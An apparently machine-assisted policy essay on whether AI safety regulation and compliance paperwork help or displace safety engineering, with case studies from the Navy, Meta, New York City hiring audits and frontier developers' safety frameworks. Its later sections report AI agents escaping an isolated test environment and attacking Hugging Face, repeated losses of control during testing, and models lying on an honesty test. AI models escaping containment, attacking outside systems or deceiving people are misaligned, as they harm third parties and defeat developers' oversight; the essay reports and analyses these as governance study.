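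Two of the Navy's advantages would be hard for an AI developer to copy. First, engineers know what makes a pipe joint hold, and no opponent is looking for new ways to break a joint that has passed its test. Second, the Navy can delay a submarine without losing customers to a rival. If paperwork takes thousands of hours, the Navy can pay for them and wait, so the paperwork is much less likely to displace engineering work.

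Re-entry control would be easier to copy. In the water company example, an update weakened a filter without anyone noticing. A developer with a similar procedure would have to list the safeguards an update might affect and retest them before releasing the update. This would create more records, but engineers would be their main users.

### Rules as limits and rules as aids

Safety researchers have long disagreed about what rules are for. The first part of *Working to rule, or working safely?*, a two-part review of the research since 1986, contrasts two views. In one, experts work out in advance the best way to do a job, management imposes it, and any departure is a violation to suppress. In the other, the people doing the job are the experts, no rulebook can foresee every situation, and competence is largely knowing how to adapt the rules.

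Each view is right about some kinds of work. Fixed limits suit beginners and the few steps that nobody should ever skip, such as testing a joint before a dive. They can also give workers grounds to stop a job. The *Thresher*'s shipyard had no such rule for its untested joints. But a fixed procedure is a poor guide to work such as red-teaming, where people look for dangers that nobody has described yet.

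In the second part, Hale and Borys (2013) try to combine the two views. They recommend that organisations monitor and revise rules together with the people who follow them. They base this proposal on other researchers' work, not on a controlled trial, so it is best understood as informed advice.

The cases give some support to the idea that safety documents work better when the people who do the work help shape them. The Nimrod's ground crews could have told the people writing its safety case how the aircraft leaked in practice. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents that set out who should do what in each phase. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had "aborted" it on the night of the crash because it involved too much manual work, and other evidence seemed to support this. If the staff who had to use the playbook had rehearsed it a few times and cut the steps they couldn't manage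 during a late-night incident, they might have followed it that night.

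## Interviews, fieldwork and audits at AI companies

Quinn Emanuel could reconstruct Cruise's response to its crash almost hour by hour because the firm had the company's emails and chat messages. Researchers who study ordinary work at AI companies rarely get such access, so most interview employees instead. Interviews can show what gets safety work funded and which duties engineers consider pointless, but not whether a product became less dangerous.

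### What practitioners say about regulation

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, a broad term that covers fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine had written studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

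Practitioners can cite legal risk to win money and staff even before anyone enforces a law. Companies that expected regulation wrote internal policies, created specialist jobs and set aside resources. A study of German practitioners found that their companies' formal requirements for explaining a model's outputs came partly from regulation and partly from customers and internal policy.

Privacy law seems to have had an especially strong effect on what practitioners worry about. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers didn't think fairness or explainability was relevant to their work. They mainly raised privacy, because of European and Californian law. In four surveys where practitioners compared different concerns, privacy consistently ranked first. This looks like a success for privacy law, but the same result would follow from the multitask model if the law had drawn attention away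 from other problems. The surveys can't show whether that happened because they measured opinions instead of hours worked.

Testing for bias also became more organised. Developers in the early studies sometimes found bias by chance, whereas many in studies after 2023 had established procedures for finding it. Regulation, public scandals and better software may each have contributed. Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies. However, one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners thought that attitudes to AI ethics had become more serious.

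In the review's other main finding, more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Managers assign engineers to core model development first, and the people who test for bias have to fit into the product team's timetable. Some said they could do only superficial tests as a result, and many feared their work was turning into box-ticking. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to defend the model.

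A legal duty doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The review found a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Many compliance professionals and product managers interviewed from 2021 to 2024 also felt unprepared to turn governance goals into instructions engineers could follow.

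In most of these accounts, product deadlines leave too little time for safety work, and people resort to box-ticking when they don't have time for anything better. Cutting the paperwork might therefore do little for safety, since managers could assign the freed hours to product work. Compliance work may still displace safety work, but these studies suggest that product work usually displaces more of it.

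According to the review, generative AI and frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, remain under-studied. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, and it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that train large general-purpose models. Researchers have also paid little attention to lawyers and compliance officers. The finding about product deadlines seems most likely to apply to frontier developers, because they compete to release models quickly. The finding about a shortage of technical knowledge seems less likely to apply, at least to the staff who design their tests.

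### A startup prepares for the AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows a small team as it worked out what the EU AI Act would require of its company. The company makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not in the Act's high-risk category, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case stricter rules applied later. Jarvers was both a researcher on the study and the company's AI Governance Officer.

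Jarvers condensed the parts of the Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements, such as logging, risk management and human oversight. In November 2025, seven engineers or developers and one product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop, which was as much time as the leadership thought the company could spare. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, what the product needed, and how the company might comply. They then placed their proposals on a chart by effort and likely impact.

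To the employees, some requirements matched improvements the team already wanted, some described existing practice, and some seemed unrelated to the quality of the product. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed one example of each for eight weeks.

| Requirement | Reaction | What the company did | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | Convergence | Installed software that records what the AI does at each step | 32 |
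| Tell users they are dealing with AI | Existing practice | Checked its chatbot and recorded why it already complied | 2 |
| Write technical documentation | Disconnection | Drew diagrams of how the system's parts fit together | 8 |

The engineers wanted logs because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and with the new software they could trace what had happened. But when the two developers installing the software ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day, because the company had an important delivery to make to a customer.

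The logging software also didn't meet the whole requirement. The Act requires logs for certain high-risk systems to identify the people who check the results, but the company's logs identified only the customer organisation. Identifying individuals would have required changing how users log in, and might have conflicted with privacy. The team had what it needed to find faults, so a shared interest between engineers and regulators may bring a company only partly into compliance.

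The chatbot was an easier case because its name, its icon and an introductory message already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI. The company changed only its records. An outsider who saw only the new compliance file could easily think the law had led the company to add these disclosures.

The developers saw almost no value in the architecture diagrams beyond compliance, and they worried about having to update them whenever the system changed. They were similarly unimpressed by formal risk management, because they thought they already managed risk by testing and reviewing code, and that a formal process would mainly serve auditors. Formal risk management fell in the high-effort, low-impact part of the chart, labelled "Money Pit".

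That reaction is awkward for frontier AI laws, which depend heavily on formal risk management. The developers may well have been right about a small product with modest risks, but engineers' confidence in a familiar system is a poor guide to whether it needs a formal assessment, as the Nimrod case showed. A frontier developer's assessment should also include tests for dangerous capabilities, which its engineers might find more useful than describing their code reviews again.

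The workshop participants rated requirements highly when they helped users or developers, and poorly when they mainly helped auditors and regulators. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that engineers take a requirement more seriously when they understand how it improves the system. They also acknowledge that outside oversight needs evidence. The company had a sensible way to produce documents that supply it. The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew the diagrams with them, so no developer had to produce the document alone.

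These are some of the few published figures for engineers' time on AI compliance. The engineers spent 32 of the 42 hours on a tool they wanted and only ten on documents. The figures can't show how much time the whole Act would require, because the researchers chose the three cases to illustrate different reactions. The technical documentation was also unfinished, partly because the European Commission had not yet published a promised template for small companies.

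After the workshop, one participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources. That agreement is more convincing than the praise, because participants had some reason to be polite. They were asked for their names on the surveys, and the colleague responsible for compliance had just run the workshop.

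The researchers took some precautions against an insider's bias. An outsider helped run the workshop and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection to the company, questioned Jarvers's interpretations every week. But the company wasn't typical, because it already held two international certifications and had volunteered to prepare for rules that didn't yet bind it. No one measured whether its products became safer.

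### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta's risk reviews are an example of how a company may respond when it finds a legally required check too slow. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. The employees said that a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review products for privacy risks. Meta also reviewed features for other harms, including harm to children and the spread of false information.

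Under the old system, a team couldn't release a feature to billions of users until risk assessors, whose job was to imagine how a change could go wrong, had approved it. This gave the assessors real power over engineering. They could stop a release, much as a missing test result can hold up a submarine under SUBSAFE.

In spring 2025 Meta began to automate its risk assessments, and planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met those requirements before it launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default.

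For example, a team adding a feature that suggests friends from users' photographs might truthfully answer no when the questionnaire asks whether the feature collects location data. A human reviewer might notice that the backgrounds of the photographs reveal where people live. The AI system might notice too, but only if the team's answers tell it enough about how the feature works, and a team that hasn't thought of the problem is unlikely to mention it.

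Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complicated issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

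There was a reasonable case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought it could reduce duplicated work if people still checked the results. The old reviews may also have missed problems. A former employee who criticised the change said outside scrutiny of new products regularly found problems Meta should have taken more seriously, and human reviewers had presumably approved many of those products.

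The effect of automated compliance on safety depends partly on who gets the time it saves. At Meta, employees saw automation as a win for product developers, who could launch sooner. It also moved some judgement about risk from specialists to the engineers building the product, who had a reason to want a quick answer. Nobody has published a comparison of the harms missed under the old and new systems, and several of the critics were anonymous, but the reporting is still good evidence of how Meta's incentives changed.

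Meta planned to leave decisions about products and user data in the European Union with its headquarters in Ireland. Europe's stricter rules for online platforms may have protected human review there, although the documents don't establish this. These reviews concern features of Meta's apps, and the company may handle tests of its AI models differently.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

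New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants that the software is used.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American employers usually aim for at least 0.8, because a lower ratio can suggest illegal discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the results. An employer could therefore obey this law without changing a biased system, though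 other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

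The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and the law lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. Two employers could use the same program and correctly reach different answers because one gives its score more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

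To comply with the law, one employer had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. The audits wouldn't show this change. It might protect applicants from a biased program or return them to equally biased human recruiters, whom nobody has to audit.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many, and perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fell below that level. Several said that clients of theirs had paid for a legally required audit and then declined to publish it.

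A lawyer could have advised those clients to keep quiet. The maximum fine under the city's law is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case based on the published figures could cost far more. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers hid bad results, but its figures are what we would expect if they did. New York State has since written into law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. That gives employers a stronger reason to fix biased software, and possibly a stronger reason not to publish evidence of it.

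The law also put the duty on companies that often couldn't do the engineering. Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to its inner workings or training data. An employer that finds bias can complain to the vendor or stop using the product, but can't repair the model. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

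Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

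The department could have done better by using its workbook for checking compliance and consulting the city's own technology office, but it did neither. A regulator that receives safety reports from frontier developers could make the same mistake and would find it harder to correct, because a shallow test is harder to spot than a missing ratio.

Frontier AI laws avoid some of the other weaknesses of Local Law 144, the hiring law. Their numerical thresholds leave a large developer less room to declare itself exempt, and their duties fall mainly on the company that can change the model. The EU Code, unlike Local Law 144, also requires a company to act on a bad result. But developers may still face some of the same temptation to disclose less.

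DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, so they can correct deficiencies before the city finds them. As with privileged red-teaming, the benefit depends on whether anyone fixes the software as well as the audit.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and said it would, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their software. Its staff could then compare an employer's published audit with how the employer uses the software. By November 2026 the city had expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), and its new commissioner had made automated decisions an early priority. Repeating the students' search could now show whether stronger enforcement leads more employers to post their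 audits, though the researchers would also need to ask how many had stopped using the software in the city.

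## Frontier developers under the first AI safety laws

Most frontier developers had published a safety framework before any law required one, so the laws' effect is better judged by what developers added after the European duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. They wrote fuller documents, and watchdogs and officials began to dispute whether developers were keeping their written promises. The clearest new technical safeguards came from a voluntary policy and from the aftermath of a serious incident.

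### Frameworks before and after

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a useful baseline because it compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025, just before California's law took effect. The European duties had applied for four months by then, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

| Element of the framework | Companies that had it, out of 12 | Companies that lacked it |
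|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

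Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft already had every element in the table. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it defines its capability thresholds, but lets the company choose them. For these five, that part of the law mostly required what they had already written. It could change more at a company like xAI. METR counted what companies had written down, so a vague sentence could count the same as a detailed procedure.

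The EU Code requires somewhat more. A company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. Microsoft's framework used qualitative thresholds, on the grounds that they were more flexible while the science was young. Companies that take this approach may have to make their thresholds more exact.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws were part of the reason. But the institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could make decisions.

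Overall grades changed little between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Meta rose from D to D+, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. More of these grades might have risen if the laws had greatly improved safety. But the grades are a crude measure, because the institute had added indicators for military use and for how companies handle major incidents. Either could lower a grade without any change in how a company tests its models.

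The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, even though xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter. A threshold without consequences would be a good example of symbolic compliance. However, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have internal procedures that the experts didn't see.

The next table separates the main changes on public record into documents and technical measures.

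| Change | Date | Kind | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Active from May 2025 | Technical | Its voluntary policy |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Document | California's law and other regulation |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports and safety roadmap | February 2026 | Document | Its revised voluntary policy |
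| Fuller frameworks at five developers | By June 2026 | Document | Legal deadlines, at least in part |
| OpenAI's stronger controls on AI agents and more isolated test environments | After July 2026 | Technical | An attack by its own agents |

The pattern suggests that the laws have so far produced mainly documents, but it may understate technical changes, because companies announce new frameworks and have good reasons to keep quiet about new security measures. A new document can also create technical work. For example, Google DeepMind's framework now covers misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, and risks from models the company uses internally, so somebody presumably had to design tests for those risks.

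Researchers have no unregulated developers for comparison, no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is, and no published figures on how frontier developers' engineers divide their time between testing and compliance. One small startup recorded 42 hours of work on the AI Act, but there are no comparable public figures for OpenAI or Google.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the best-known promises in any safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied since 2023 that the company would pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. No law had required the promise, and California's law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping it.

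Anthropic's old policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. To meet this standard, its engineers developed increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic counts this as a success of the policy, because making the safeguards a condition of launch showed its growing workforce that they were important.

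Anthropic's account of its filters is some of the best evidence from any frontier developer that a written rule can strengthen engineering, although it is self-reported. The company might have built some filters anyway, but the rule made them a condition of launch, which gave the people building them a strong claim on the company's time.

The policy worked less well when the evidence about a threshold was unclear. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

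Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it declares that the model has crossed, it must spend a year improving security while its rivals keep selling, but if it decides that the evidence falls short, it can launch next month. This incentive can affect the decision even if nobody lies, because managers can ask for one more test or give more weight to the one expert who doubts the result.

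Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged this problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

The strength of the pressure should depend on how much the safeguards cost. Anthropic adopted the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether its models had reached a threshold, and it described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. Later levels might have been far more expensive. RAND, a research organisation, has described a standard of security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

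The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It moves stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also drops a threshold for automated research, under which Anthropic would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. The remaining threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, no longer requires that argument.

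In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, even if that meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause that let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. Anthropic chose the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

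Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer the third option, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. They still expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and they doubt a report admitting high risk would get the same attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure.

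Critics judge Anthropic more harshly. Gallagher, writing about the work of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, cites a 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Many people had thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitment. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

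Anthropic's revision reduces the incentive to deny that a model is dangerous, but largely by reducing the consequences of admitting it. Outside experts could instead decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Or a policy could require smaller safeguards at earlier signs of danger, so that a company never faces a huge expense because of one test result. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap. This would help protect safety work from other demands and give outsiders a figure to check.

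The duties Anthropic dropped were its own, so this doesn't show that legal duties displace safety work. But companies would feel the same pressure under a law that attached expensive requirements to a threshold and let each company judge its own models, and fines would increase that pressure. A law would also bind competitors, though, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. Williams and Freund point out that by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

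Anthropic's separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, doesn't solve the problem. Gallagher says that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, even a clean compliance audit would reveal little about safety.

Gallagher proposes borrowing from accounting, where a company's auditors check its books against standards written by an expert private board, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites as a dissenting voice, thinks the lack of prescribed technical methods in California's law may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to keep up. No expert board exists yet for frontier AI, but one might address his concern because it could revise a standard without waiting for a legislature.

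### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's law had been in effect for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place, and that the framework was now legally binding.

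OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

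The tests are the weak point in this defence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used substitute measures while it developed better ones. It therefore exempted the model from safeguards based on a capability it couldn't yet measure well. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

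Several outside researchers thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had broken its promise, though a court might disagree. For safety, the meaning of the sentence matters less than whether the model was likely to misbehave and whether the safeguards would have helped. Once breaking a framework can lead to a fine, however, a company has a reason to spend its effort on what the sentence means. But the law also gave the Midas Project's complaint more force than it would have had if the promise had been voluntary.

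The fines were small for a company of OpenAI's size. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is 730,000 times as large. Several violations would cost more, however, and a company may worry much more about its reputation or a court order.

California's attorney general didn't announce a case. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lack of a public case therefore doesn't show that the state rejected the complaint.

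Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing for the company because the law lets companies choose their own plans and change them when necessary.

Gallagher describes two other disputes that help distinguish failures of documentation from failures of engineering. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones that confirmed the update was safe to launch.

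A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If both Google and Gallagher are right, Google's engineers tested the update before launch, and the failure was publishing the safety document a week late. That delay matters for public trust, but it is much less serious than releasing an untested model.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The following week, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models, but such models can act more independently than chatbots, so dishonesty may be more dangerous in them. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time.

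Numerical limits like xAI's make a breach easy to spot, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute wants more of them. They also give engineers a target. The 49% score could be a coincidence, or xAI could have worked on that test until the model passed. These cases come from a watchdog that looks for broken promises, and nobody has counted the promises that companies kept.

### The attack on Hugging Face

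In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face days later.

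The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out some of its public models' safeguards during experiments. There can be a good reason for this, because testers may not learn what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. The EU Code and most of the frameworks METR compared call for tests that reveal a model's full abilities. But such tests are safe only if the environment can contain the model and somebody is watching it.

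Good marks for testing evidently didn't guarantee either. Only weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of evaluations and its work with outside testers. But the same report advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, not afterwards. Experts who read published evidence can notice a missing procedure like this, but they are unlikely to find a hole in a test environment.

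The attack also revived the question of who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework has a level above "High", called "Critical", which requires safeguards even while a model is in development. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the model seemed to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought the same. If they were right, the framework should have restricted OpenAI's work on the model during development.

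OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and much more investment in stopping misbehaviour quickly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These engineering measures seem more substantial than anything OpenAI has publicly attributed to a safety law. By the time California served a subpoena in the autumn, the company said it had already strengthened safeguards across its research systems. The lawsuit came later, so it can't have caused those changes, though fear of being sued might have.

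OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is true, product work displaced safety engineering, much as employees at other AI companies have described. The accusation comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, but the admission about monitoring makes it more believable.

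### California's lawsuit

The state had begun a formal investigation before it issued the subpoena. The California Department of Justice also said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and kept testing models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them.

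The first of the two claims uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, and in it the state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, but SB 53 could still be relevant because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

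The older laws carry smaller fines but allow wider remedies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to improve containment or monitoring would affect engineering far more directly than a duty to publish a framework, but a judge would have to decide, or ask experts, which measures were good enough.

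Legal pressure has already led OpenAI to disclose more than it had voluntarily. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR noted was more than it had disclosed publicly. The count is OpenAI's own, and the cases were not necessarily all attacks on outsiders. Still, safety researchers could learn a great deal from a detailed account of each one.

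The state says it hasn't received one so far. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's objection that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

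OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published detailed technical reports, including independent ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the state's account, because a company can publish a long technical report, in wording its lawyers have approved, and still resist giving its raw records to an official who might sue it. Breach lawyers recommend roughly this approach after a cyberattack. It may help the company's defence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the engineers have found the real cause.

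A second lawsuit shows how developers' frankness about risk can be used in court. Four days before the state sued, four non-profit groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The groups allege that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly".

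A lawyer who reads that complaint might advise executives to say less about danger, and engineers to choose softer words in a safety report. But companies that raise money from the public have to tell investors about serious risks. The non-profits quote a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

No court has ruled on the state's claims. If California wins, older laws will have required more of a frontier developer than the statute written specifically for frontier AI. The federal government has already used older law to restrict frontier models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Export controls can stop a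 release immediately, but they don't give a developer's safety team a standard to work towards.

The European Commission began with formal requests for information, but in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex it could also use its new powers to test how long the model can work on its own, whereas The Midas Project had to rely mainly on what OpenAI published.
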